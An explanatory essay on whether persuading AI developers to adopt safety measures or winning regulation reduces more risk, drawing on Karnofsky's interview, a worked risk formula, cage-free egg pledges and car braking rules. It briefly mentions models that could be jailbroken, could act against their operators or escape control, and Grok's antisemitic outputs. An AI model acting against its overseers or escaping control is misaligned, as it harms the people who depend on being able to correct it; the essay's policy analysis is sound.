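# Company Safety Measures and Government Regulation of AI: Which Is Easier to Win and Which Reduces More Risk

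## Company measures and regulation, and how to compare them

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and many researchers, including some at those companies, think these models could do great harm. For instance, a model might give an amateur the knowledge to make a biological weapon, or it might act against the people who run it. Anyone who wants to lower these risks has two broad options. One is to persuade a developer, from inside or outside the company, to test its models more thoroughly or guard them better. The other is to change the law so that every developer has to do so.

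Work on company safety measures and work on government regulation compete for the same people and money, so it matters which achieves more. In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued that people worried about AI put too much of their effort into seeking regulation and too little into shaping what companies do, because companies are much easier to influence. He made this argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, though he agreed that regulation could do more good.

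### The two routes

A company-level measure is a safety practice that a developer chooses to adopt, whether its leaders, its staff or outside critics prompted the choice. For example, no law required Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to build its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters make it much harder to jailbreak a model, which means to trick it into giving help that its developer wants it to refuse.

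Regulation means government rules that bind developers and carry penalties. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and the state can seek civil penalties from those that do not.

A practice can start as a company measure and later become regulation. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and the early adopters did so voluntarily. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, observed in 2025 that most AI regulation then in force or expected borrowed heavily from these frameworks.

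Four terms help to compare company measures with regulation. Tractability is how much a given amount of effort raises the chance of a change. Effect size is how much risk or harm falls if the change happens. Coverage is the share of relevant firms or activity that a measure applies to. A pledge by two of five developers has 40% coverage if all five are the same size, and more if those two have most of the users. Compliance is the extent to which the covered firms do what they promised or what the law requires. A measure can have high coverage and low compliance, such as a law that applies to every firm in a country but that half of them ignore, or the reverse, such as a pledge that a single firm makes and fully keeps.

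### Karnofsky's argument

Wiblin suggested that mandatory rules ought to be the easier way to handle AI, since no company would have to hold back while its rivals pressed on. All of them would face the same limits and keep roughly their relative positions. Karnofsky fully conceded the point. He said that the science of making AI systems safe is immature and that nobody knows whether it will succeed, so high assurance would require an end to the race between developers and rules that bind everyone. He therefore sees no way to reach a low level of risk unless government policy plays an important role.

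Karnofsky disputes that the route with the better outcome is necessarily the better place to put effort. When a government acts, many interested parties fight over every line of the law. A company can decide alone, and it may agree to a measure that is cheap and would look bad to refuse. Karnofsky had seen this at Open Philanthropy, which funded campaigns asking grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. He regards that programme as the organisation's most successful.

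The argument applies only to measures that place little burden on a company and still help more than trivially. Campaigners who accept it would also have to settle for making the situation better rather than good. Karnofsky thinks it a shame to forgo such improvements while holding out for a law that would do far more.

Karnofsky's view of the AI race explains why he gives so much weight to how little a safeguard burdens a company. He thinks too many developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and that they would welcome a slowdown by Anthropic because it would improve their own chances of winning. He therefore rejects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would prefer to go slowly but speeds up because the others do. If he is right, few developers will follow a firm that makes a large sacrifice, but a safeguard that burdens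 them little has some chance of spreading.

Anthropic's later position fits that boundary. In October 2026, the company filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, without waiting for its rivals, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

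AI developers are bigger than grocers, and Karnofsky expects them to be more willing to ignore a protest. He also thinks more of the work is in figuring out what to ask for. An idea for making a model safer tends to fail in many ways when tried and to cost more than expected, so somebody has to fix those problems before other firms will adopt it. Once a cheap version exists, light pressure may be enough. Developers already compete for staff by claiming to care about safety, and press coverage of which firms adopt which measures can change how employees feel about their employer.

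Wiblin's counterexample was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. After an update, its model Grok identified as Hitler and made antisemitic statements. The press covered the episode, but the company carried on and kept hiring. Karnofsky replied that even xAI has a safety framework and takes some measures. He added that uneven standards across the industry, though far from what he wants, would still leave the world a good deal safer than no effort would. However, a published policy is weak evidence that a company has changed its conduct, and bad publicity had little visible effect on xAI after the Grok episode.

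The judgement that regulation was hard to win partly reflected conditions in mid-2025, when Karnofsky found the policy environment inhospitable. He thought slightly too much effort was going into policy, especially US federal policy. He said the environment might change, most likely because of new evidence about the risks or an incident that made them concrete, and he doubted that more public statements would do much.

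Karnofsky is not neutral, as he has said himself. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of its technical staff to help craft its safety strategy. He says he reports to the chief science officer, advises the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, and spends much of his time on its safety framework. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

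In the interview Wiblin put the couple's stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. It is now worth far more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a *Forbes* estimate that each co-founder holds about 1.8% of the company, or some $6.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Karnofsky called the worry about his incentives legitimate and told listeners to judge the argument without trusting him. The conflict matters most for his claim that a person can do great good by working at a company like Anthropic, and less for his concession that low risk requires government policy, which does not obviously benefit his employer.

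### How one developer's work can reach the others

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Safeguards that protected only its own models would achieve little, because Karnofsky expects at least a couple of rivals to have models about as good. Most of the benefit he hopes for has to reach beyond the company, and he described three ways this could happen.

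Karnofsky is most excited about measures that are easy to adopt and that other developers copy. A developer takes an idea that would reduce risk, finds out what goes wrong with it, and improves it until it requires little money, barely slows the developer down, and leaves the product almost as useful. He compared this to solar power, which needed heavy investment in research before it could compete with coal on its merits. His example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour, and which spread throughout the industry. He acknowledged that the example is disputed, because some people regard the method as a commercial improvement that made models more useful and did nothing for safety.

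Developers may also compete to be seen as responsible. If talented people prefer to work for a careful company, that company gains an advantage in hiring, and its rivals have a reason to become more careful too. These rivals may then come up with safeguards that the first company never thought of. The hiring advantage also makes safety work easier to sustain, since a company with better staff can spend some of their time on safety and still keep up. Karnofsky pointed out that this incentive could reverse if most of the best safety-minded people went to the least careful companies, where they might seem to be needed most, because carelessness would then become an advantage in recruiting. His rule of thumb is that eight or nine in ten of them should join the most responsible company they can find.

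The remaining way is to give the public evidence. A company with powerful and popular models can see how people use them and how the models behave in tests and in ordinary use. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, tracks trends in how people use Claude while protecting customers' privacy. Publishing such findings can inform voters and governments even if no competitor changes anything, and it might create the support for regulation that Karnofsky found missing in 2025.

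Statements from a company's own staff can't easily establish how well this works in practice, so a critic's concessions carry more weight. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, calls that strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

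However, critics of Anthropic often argue that a safety-minded company at the frontier adds to the race and may hasten the dangers it wants to prevent. Karnofsky partly agrees. He thinks AI progress would slow somewhat if everyone with his views left the field, and he would like it to be slower. But he expects the slowdown to be slight, because the remaining developers would absorb the investment and much of the talent, and he judges that the world would be worse off on balance. Both he and the critics are guessing at the size of the slowdown.

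### The comparison as a formula

The argument trades a higher chance of success against a smaller effect. A simple product puts both on one scale:

Expected reduction = chance of success for a given effort × coverage × compliance × cut in risk at each complying firm × baseline risk

Baseline risk is the risk that exists if nobody makes the change. It can be measured in any unit that can be added up, such as expected deaths per year.

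The numbers in this example are invented. Five firms each carry 2 units of risk, 10 in all. Advocates can spend the same budget on either a company campaign or a push for a law. The campaign has a 60% chance of persuading two firms, which would then keep their word and cut their risk by 30%. The law has a 10% chance of passing. It would cover all five firms, with 90% compliance, and cut the risk at complying firms by 60%.

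| Invented example | Company campaign | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 10% |
| Coverage | 40% (2 of 5 firms) | 100% |
| Compliance | 100% | 90% |
| Cut in risk at each complying firm | 30% | 60% |
| Baseline risk | 10 units | 10 units |
| Risk removed if it succeeds | 1.2 units | 5.4 units |
| Expected reduction | 0.72 units | 0.54 units |

The law would remove four and a half times as much risk as the campaign, yet the campaign is the better use of the budget. This example illustrates Karnofsky's argument, but the result is fragile. The law becomes the better choice once its chance of passing exceeds 13.3% (0.72 divided by 5.4), and hardly anyone can tell a 10% chance from a 14% chance when a bill is still being drafted. The estimates therefore don't justify an advocate's certainty about which option is better in a case like this.

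The company campaign does better, however, if other firms copy its measure. If the measure spreads from two firms to four, its value doubles to 1.44 units, and the law then needs a chance of 26.7% to match it. This is why Karnofsky's hopes for company work depend so heavily on measures that other developers will adopt.

A comparison should also account for how long each measure lasts and what would have happened without the effort to win it. When the units are risk per year and the risk stays constant, the law in the example is worth more than the campaign if it lasts more than a third longer than the company measure. If the two firms had a 30% chance of adopting the measure without a campaign, the campaign adds only 30 percentage points, and its value falls to 0.36 units, less than the law's. This reduction is especially likely for measures that firms lose little by adopting, since they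 may well have adopted them anyway.

Estimates of how much a law would reduce risk need as much scrutiny as estimates for a company pledge. Developers and others fight over every line of a bill, so the version that passes may be weak. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. For a law like that, the 60% in the example would be far too high, and the law might not reduce risk at all or might even increase it.

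Success on one route can also change the odds on the other. Karnofsky sees much of the modest company work as a prototype for regulation, which lets people find the faults in a rule before a government imposes it. But voluntary action can also reduce the demand or support for a law, an effect called crowding out. Suppose other people's work already gives the law in the example a 10% chance of passing. If a successful company campaign raised that chance to 15%, the campaign's value would rise by about 0.16 units. If a successful campaign instead prevented the law from passing, the campaign's value would fall by about 0.32 units, which is almost half, but would still be positive. Both figures ignore the overlap between a pledge and a law that cover the same firms.

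### Harms that follow the least protected model

The formula treats each firm's risk as separate, so reducing the risk at one firm helps regardless of what the others do. Some harms work this way. For example, Karnofsky worries about chatbots that flatter their users and reinforce their delusions. If one developer trains its model not to do this, that model's users benefit whether or not its rivals do the same.

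Deliberate misuse can work differently because, as Wiblin pointed out, a person who wants help with a biological weapon can shop around for the model with the weakest safeguards. The forum post *I’m skeptical that corporate AI safety commitments work like @Holden Karnofsky suggests* uses this to object to the comparison with eggs. Winning over one food company for a few months already helps hens, but one AI developer that doesn't take part, perhaps only briefly, could undo most of what the others achieved.

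The invented example gives the opposite ranking for such a harm. The baseline is again 10 units, but every misuser now turns to the least protected model. After a successful campaign, three firms are still unprotected, so the misusers go to them, the risk stays at 10 units, and the campaign is worth nothing. The law's value depends on what 90% compliance means. If it is the chance that all five firms comply, the law is still worth 0.54 units. If each firm independently has a 90% chance of complying, all five will comply only 59% of the time, and the value drops to about 0.35 units.

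Company campaigns can still reduce harms of this kind, but only if every firm takes part. A campaign that got all five firms to cut their risk by 30% would remove 3 units of risk. If it had an 18% chance of success, its expected reduction would be 0.54 units, the same as the law's.

Real misusers probably fall somewhere in between. Some will not know which model is weakest, or will give up after a refusal. If a quarter of the misuse that the two protected firms prevent moves elsewhere and succeeds, the campaign's value falls from 0.72 to 0.54 and the two routes tie. The forum post similarly concedes that coverage of perhaps 60% during a critical period might still reduce the risk significantly. The share of misusers who switch and the quality of the weakest model available to them are therefore worth measuring.

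Wiblin then applied the objection about misuse to AI systems that escape control, where the outcome might depend on the most reckless company at the frontier. Karnofsky's answer is stronger here. He argued that if the companies with the best models and most of the customers take reasonable precautions, their systems will have most of the resources and can help detect and stop a dangerous one. He noted that police work under more constraints than criminals do, yet the rule of law mostly survives. On this view, precautions are very valuable even if only some companies take them, provided that the leaders do. He admitted that there is a problem if the careless companies are not behind. He was also less confident about biology, where he thinks attackers have the greatest advantage over defenders.

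A more pessimistic school, which Wiblin associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubts that modest improvements help at all. It holds that the chance of a good outcome stays near zero until developers have done a very large number of things right, and only then rises steeply. If so, a 30% cut in risk at two firms would achieve nothing, and a law that cut risk by 60% might not achieve anything either. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He sees a wide gap between an AI that sometimes does what its makers did not want and one that tries to take over the world, and he thinks ordinary measures can reduce the chance of the latter. Comparing campaigns with laws will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how hard the technical problem is.

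### Four questions for each case

Nobody has reliable figures for most terms of the formula. Asking the same four questions about each past case, in AI and in other industries, can still show roughly how large each term tends to be.

Judging how hard a change was to win includes counting the years and money it took and the attempts that failed. A list of only successful campaigns or enacted laws makes either route look easier than it was. A win also looks larger than it was if the firms were about to act anyway.

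Measures can be compared by how many firms they covered, but a count of signatories can be misleading when most of the risk comes from firms that did not sign. For harms that depend on the least protected model, the important fact is whether any firm stayed out.

The effect of a company measure or regulation depends on how well firms comply and how much complying reduces their risk. A firm can honour a pledge in full and reduce its risk very little if the pledge describes what it was already doing.

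One way to compare measures is by how long they last. A company can withdraw a measure by the same kind of decision that created it, and Karnofsky himself advises against relying on any single promise from an AI company, because the company may later decide the promise was a mistake. Statutes are usually harder to undo, though a later legislature can repeal them and a federal law can override a state's.

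## Corporate pledges and laws on cage-free eggs

Karnofsky drew his argument from the campaigns against battery cages, which confine laying hens so tightly that they cannot flap their wings. Cage-free hens live loose in a barn and often never go outdoors. Tyler Johnston, who campaigned for cage-free eggs before he turned to AI, writes in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that going cage-free cuts the hours a hen spends suffering by nearly 50%.

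Company pledges and US state laws on eggs mostly set the same standard, so a hen gains about as much from either. The comparison therefore depends on how hard each was to win, how many hens each reached and whether companies complied.

### How the campaigns won pledges

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that when Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, many advocates were protesting with fake blood, handing out leaflets for veganism or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Bollard and Buckland (2025) recall in *Crunch time for cage-free* that around 2012 the Humane Society of the United States lost hope of ever getting the egg industry to give up cages. It backed a compromise federal bill that would have moved hens into larger "enriched" cages, but the pork industry, which feared any law on farm animal welfare, blocked it.

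Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who favoured going to companies directly. A corporate campaign starts with a request specific enough for outsiders to check, such as buying only cage-free eggs by 2025. Campaigners target grocers, restaurant chains and food manufacturers because these companies have brands to protect, whereas shoppers have rarely heard of the egg producers. Some groups negotiate politely. If the company refuses, others run petitions, advertisements and protests until it makes a public pledge with a deadline. Karnofsky said ten protesters could be enough.

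Campaigners then praise the company, partly so that its rivals will hear. Johnston gives the example of Mercy For Animals, which commended the fast-food chain Popeyes for a pledge on chicken welfare even though it did not think the chain had solved the problem. Each new pledge makes the next company's refusal more conspicuous and assures egg producers that they will have buyers if they convert their barns.

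In March 2015, a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills was still largely endorsing enriched cages. McDonald's pledged to go cage-free later that year, and most of the other big US pledges came in quick succession in 2015 and 2016, according to *Cage-free in the US* (2025). From 2015 to 2017, fewer than 50 full-time advocates won pledges from more than 300 US food companies with more than 240 million hens in their supply chains, according to Bollard.

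Those numbers make the pledges look easier to win than they were. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the early pledges, which came before its funding. Advocates had also spent years on undercover investigations and a 2008 California ballot measure, and both helped make companies receptive.

### How many companies kept their word

Karnofsky put adherence to the pledges at about 50%, "maybe more". The Humane League, one of the main campaign groups, reports that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before.

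The gap comes mostly from which pledges each figure includes. Bollard and Buckland counted over 2,700 pledges worldwide in June 2025, and companies had fulfilled over 1,400 of them, or about 52%. Many of the others were not yet due. The Humane League's figure leaves those out, and with them most of the large US pledges, which had 2025 deadlines. Both figures count every pledge equally, so a single hotel has the same weight as Walmart.

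Counting hens avoids that problem. In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life* (2019), Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities cited an estimate that US companies with pledges use the eggs of 210 to 270 million hens. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the country's cage-free flock at 148.8 million on July 1, 2026, after most of the deadlines had passed. Even if all those hens laid for companies with pledges, that would be 55% to 71% of the number needed. For the United States, Karnofsky's rough figure is therefore more accurate than 92%.

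McDonald's, Starbucks, Amazon and Costco, some of the biggest buyers, went cage-free as promised. Walmart, Target and Kroger backed out, and Albertsons and Marriott quietly deleted their promises to reach 100%. Companies kept retreating after the deadline. Chick-fil-A now calls its 2026 target uncertain, according to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*. In August 2026, The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) listed Hershey, Danone and Campbell's among the food manufacturers that had finished the switch, and Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood among those that had removed their policies.

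The companies that fell short blamed weak demand, high prices and bird flu. Bollard and Buckland checked the prices. In mid-2025 a dozen cage-free eggs cost US producers only 19 cents more than a dozen from caged hens. At a Target in Chicago, however, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $1.70 more than the cheapest caged dozen, which sold for $2.99. In neighbouring Michigan, where the law bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland infer that supermarkets earn a higher margin on cage-free eggs where they can also sell caged ones. Bollard's programme funded the campaigns, so he has a stake in their reputation, but anyone can check shelf prices. These prices suggest that a company may break a pledge even when keeping it costs little, if breaking it is more profitable.

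Even so, the American flock has changed a great deal. The figures below come from USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026).

| Date | Cage-free share of US hens | Cage-free hens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 12.7% | 37.3 |
| End of 2017 | 16.0% | 52.4 |
| End of 2019 | 23.4% | 79.7 |
| End of 2021 | 33.6% | 111.1 |
| End of 2023 | 38.5% | 123.9 |
| End of 2025 | 45.8% | 140.5 |
| March 2026 | 46.4% | 146.4 |

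By May 2026 the share was about 48%, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. Bird flu inflates the percentages somewhat, because it has hit caged flocks harder. US producers lost 15.2 million laying hens to it in the first three months of 2026, and 85% of those hens were in cages. But the number of cage-free hens also nearly quadrupled in a decade, which bird flu cannot explain.

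### What the campaigns achieved per dollar

Šimčikas estimated that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns between 2005 and 2018 would affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life. He set this 90% confidence interval by judgement. The estimate covers pledges about both laying hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat).

For hens, he estimated that the pledging companies use eggs from 240 to 390 million birds that would not have been cage-free anyway. He expected companies to follow through for 48% to 84% of them. He multiplied the resulting number of hens by the number of years the pledges would make a difference (4 to 36, with a mean of 15) and divided by $36 million to $84 million of spending. With that mean and the midpoints of the other ranges, the result is about 52 hen-years per dollar.

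The number of years a pledge matters is the weakest input. In this model, a pledge stops mattering once a law would have forced the same change, or once the company disappears or goes back to caged eggs. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the estimate is directly proportional to the number of years. Spending is also uncertain. Šimčikas included undercover investigations but left out campaigns for laws and the future cost of holding companies to their pledges. Compassion in World Farming, one large group, estimates that following up a pledge costs as much as winning it, which would halve the result.

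His guess about follow-through has held up fairly well. He gave a range of 33% to 85% for the United States alone, and the hen count above falls within it. He also cited a survey in which egg producers predicted, on average, that 43% of eggs would be cage-free in 2025. At the end of that year, 45.8% of hens were cage-free.

For chickens raised for meat, campaigners had asked for slower-growing breeds and other improvements, which are likely to make chicken more expensive. Without costly enforcement, Šimčikas expected only the most socially responsible companies to comply, and his average guess for follow-through was 24%. The cage-free result is therefore a poor guide to what pledges achieve when the request is expensive. It is also an average over past spending, and campaigners may have targeted the easiest companies first.

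### What the laws added

European governments acted long before the American pledges. In 1999 the European Union agreed to ban battery cages. The ban covered every producer in the bloc, but it did not take effect until 2012 and still allowed enriched cages. In 2025, 38% of European hens were still in cages of some kind. The European Commission had promised to propose a full phase-out by 2023, but it missed that date and in June 2025 was only calling for evidence.

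In the United States, the progress came from the states. California's voters approved Proposition 2 against battery cages in 2008 and the stronger Proposition 12 in 2018. Starting in 2022, Proposition 12 banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, including eggs from other states. It took full effect about three years after the vote, whereas many companies had given themselves nearly ten years to keep their pledges. Eleven states have now passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens, according to Food Industry Executive. Fox News counted at least nine states that require eggs on sale to be cage-free.

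Opponents have repeatedly challenged these laws in court and in Congress. Pork producers sued over Proposition 12, which also covers pigs, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023 by five votes to four. Members of Congress tried in 2013 and 2018 to override state farm animal laws through the King Amendment, and in 2025 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, urged Congress to overturn the state bans on caged eggs. In July 2025 the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules. When egg prices rose, Nevada's governor also suspended that state's ban for 120 days, and Arizona's governor delayed her state's ban by seven years.

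The failed federal bill suggests that laws were much harder to win than pledges, but the California ballot measures do not. Supporters spent $10.5 million on Proposition 2 and $12.5 million on Proposition 12, according to figures that Šimčikas collected. Californians eat the eggs of about 39 million hens, so the two measures together reached about 1.7 hens per dollar, or 3.1 for Proposition 12 alone. The same calculation for the pledges, with the midpoints of his ranges, gives about 3.5. The comparison is crude, since the ballot measures also protected pigs and calves, and some of California's eggs would have been cage-free without them. Still, a factor of two is well short of the "massively higher" tractability that Karnofsky described. His picture of interested parties fighting over every line fits Congress better than it fits a ballot measure, which goes straight to the voters. However,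 many states do not allow such measures, and there is no national equivalent.

No study seems to separate the effect of the laws from that of the pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that a rise in fulfilled pledges does not prove that campaigns caused it, because laws may explain part of the rise.

A rough calculation can put an upper limit on the laws' direct effect. Šimčikas calculated that California, Washington, Massachusetts and Oregon account for about 17.7% of US egg consumption. Michigan, Colorado and a few smaller states have since joined them, bringing the total to roughly a quarter by population. If every egg sold in these states were now cage-free because of the law, and the share elsewhere had stayed at its 2015 level of 12.7%, the national share would be about 34.5%. The actual share is about 48%, so the laws would directly explain about 22 of the 35 percentage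 points of growth, and pledges, ordinary demand and bird flu would explain the other 13. The laws' true contribution is probably smaller, because companies such as Costco would have sold cage-free eggs in those states anyway.

Kroger sells only cage-free eggs in states that require it and still sells caged eggs elsewhere, although its pledge covered both. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* criticises the company for this. Bollard and Buckland found that the large companies that missed their targets were all at least 25% cage-free, and they suspect that state laws are the main reason. But McDonald's and Costco changed their supply even in states with no such law, so a pledge can work without one.

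Each route also helped the other, and there is little sign in this case that either crowded the other out. Animal Charity Evaluators credits work on Proposition 2 with leading to the McDonald's pledge, since companies expected producers to go cage-free anyway. In turn, a company that has already promised to buy cage-free eggs has less reason to fight a law that forces its competitors to do the same. Josh Balk, who worked on both kinds of campaign at the Humane Society, told Šimčikas that legislators and companies each want to know what the other is doing.

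### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Cage-free eggs were an unusually good demand. Šimčikas points out that switching to them helps a great many animals, costs little, makes sense to the public, needs no new technology and is easy to check. AI safeguards seldom have all these advantages. An outsider can see whether a supermarket sells caged eggs but cannot easily tell whether a developer tested a model properly, and some of the safeguards people most want do not exist yet.

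Companies also prefer vague promises. A food company will readily say that it cares about animals but resist naming a standard and a date. When Johnston graded the safety policies that 16 AI companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, he found that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. Campaigners who want something specific from an AI developer often find that experts have not agreed on the right test or safeguard. Animal groups similarly did not know which slower-growing breeds of broiler were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved after finishing its research. AI developers could likewise promise to run tests that a trusted outside body approves later, if such a body existed.

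Another objection is that AI developers may have more to lose by giving in. A company usually gives in when it expects a campaign to hurt it more than meeting the demand would. A restaurant chain can calculate the cost of cage-free eggs, which are only one of its ingredients. An AI developer that falls slightly behind its rivals might lose a market worth far more than any protest could cost it. Google declared an internal emergency when chatbots appeared that might compete with it, even though it held more than 90% of web search.

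However, a race also makes a good public image more valuable. A developer in a close contest could fall behind if it lost staff or customers, or if its managers spent months on a dispute. A campaign that threatens even a short delay may therefore be more powerful against an AI developer than against a grocer. Because the race makes both giving in and holding out more damaging to the developer, the outcome depends on what the campaign asks for. Pressure might get a developer to publish its test results, but it is very unlikely to make one stop training models while its rivals continue.

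In *I’m skeptical that corporate AI safety commitments work like @Holden Karnofsky suggests*, Ulrik Horn raised the most serious difficulty, which is that an AI developer that stays out of a pledge, even briefly, may undo the others' gains, while a food company would not. If a dangerous capability escapes, nobody can take it back. Hens still benefit when a grocer goes cage-free seven years late, though they suffer in the meantime, but an AI developer that adopted a safeguard seven years late might already have released dozens of models without it.

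The record on eggs strengthens this objection. After activists had campaigned for a decade on an ideal request, American companies had secured at most 55% to 71% of the cage-free hens they needed. That rate of compliance delivers most of the benefit to hens, but when an AI harm depends on the least protected model, the same rate could leave an unguarded model available the whole time.

The main reply, which Horn concedes, is that partial coverage during a critical period may still help. This reply is strongest if the complying companies have the most capable models, because people seeking to misuse AI would then get worse help elsewhere. There are also far fewer frontier developers than food companies, so persuading all of them is more realistic.

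Egg pledges are also not quite as independent of one another as the objection assumes. If only a few companies switch, others can buy more caged eggs and leave total production unchanged. Šimčikas thought this unlikely to matter in the United States, because the pledges there called for many more cage-free hens than existed. He expected the pledges to reduce the supply of caged eggs even for companies that hadn't pledged, because producers have little reason to build new cages once most buyers refuse caged eggs. This seems to have happened. In 2024, Bollard asked makers of hen housing at the industry's largest trade show about their sales, and almost all said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. Companies that never made a pledge may eventually have no caged eggs to buy. AI developers, by contrast, mostly build their own safeguards, so one developer can go without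 them no matter how many of its rivals adopt them.

### Outside pressure on AI companies

Johnston worries that campaigns can discourage companies from being open about safety. He was responding to ControlAI advertisements that opposed AI developers' safety policies as inadequate and quoted the developers' leaders warning that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston wanted leaders to give such warnings and companies to publish such policies, even weak ones. If campaigners use both against the companies, he argued, executives may stop talking about the danger, and a company may decide that publishing an imperfect policy brings more trouble than publishing none. Developers that deny the risks would meanwhile escape attention.

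One reader replied that the public deserves to know when people build something they believe might kill everyone, and that outrage is a fair response. Another argued that companies need both more praise and more pressure, and that radical groups make moderate demands look reasonable. Johnston agreed that this can work when radicals address the issue in general, but said it doesn't work when they attack the modest improvement itself. In his experience, groups that called cage-free eggs a scam had mainly spread the false belief that the reform was worthless. The second reader then withdrew the objection.

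His worry is about how campaigners choose their targets, and the egg campaigns suggest a remedy. The Humane League's 2026 report put companies in its "Hall of Shame" for deleting their policies or failing to report progress, and put those that had finished the switch in a "Hall of Fame". Under a scheme like that, a company fares worse if it stays silent than if it discloses its progress. A campaign against AI developers could begin with those that publish no safety policy or test results, and Johnston's public grading of the Seoul policies was a step in that direction.

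Evidence from real campaigns against AI companies is still thin, and the clearest result so far involved government officials. When OpenAI planned to remove its business from its nonprofit parent's control, the attorneys general of California and Delaware began to investigate. Johnston set up a web page to help people send them letters, because he thought elected officials who seldom hear from the public on such matters might listen. He did not expect them to block the plan but thought their scrutiny could change the terms. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, saying it had decided this after talks with both offices. Nobody knows how much the letters contributed. But unlike protesters outside a restaurant, the officials had legal powers over their target, and OpenAI gave up far more than it would have by adopting an inexpensive safeguard.

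## Self-regulation in cars, chemicals and nuclear power

Food companies made their egg pledges separately, and outside campaigners tracked who complied. In other industries, companies have agreed on safety practices together, through a joint promise or an association that sets rules for its members. Researchers call this industry self-regulation. Carmakers, chemical companies and nuclear power operators in the United States have all tried it, and the data on each are good enough to judge roughly how it went. They differed in whether they had a backstop, meaning a regulator, insurer or court able to act if self-regulation fails.

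### Automatic braking: a quick pledge and a slow rule

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver reacts too late. In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make it standard equipment. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers.

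The 20 companies represented more than 99% of the US new-car market (NHTSA 2016). They pledged to fit the brakes to virtually all cars and lighter trucks by September 2022, and to trucks of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds by September 2025. When IIHS announced the agreement, it reported NHTSA's estimate that a formal rule would have taken three years longer. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries during those three years.

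The carmakers seem to have largely kept their pledge. Automatic braking is now standard on almost all light vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026). That is a far better record than companies have on eggs, although a market-wide figure from 2026 does not show that every carmaker met the 2022 deadline. Some carmakers would have fitted the brakes without a pledge, since the technology was already on sale.

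The pledge was easy to check, because a new car either has the system or does not. It also set a low standard. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests. It did not have to prevent the collision or recognise pedestrians.

Congress ordered a binding standard in November 2021, and NHTSA issued one in the spring of 2024. As Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a new car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must engage at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

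The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024 the agency granted parts of the request but left the rule largely unchanged. The association sued to overturn it in January 2025, calling it "practically impossible with available technology", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. In its statement announcing the suit, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the association praised automatic braking as "game-changing", so carmakers objected to the test, not the equipment. Three days after the association sued, the incoming Trump administration froze new rules for review. The court then suspended the case at the government's request, and according to Harris and colleagues it was still on hold in April 2026.

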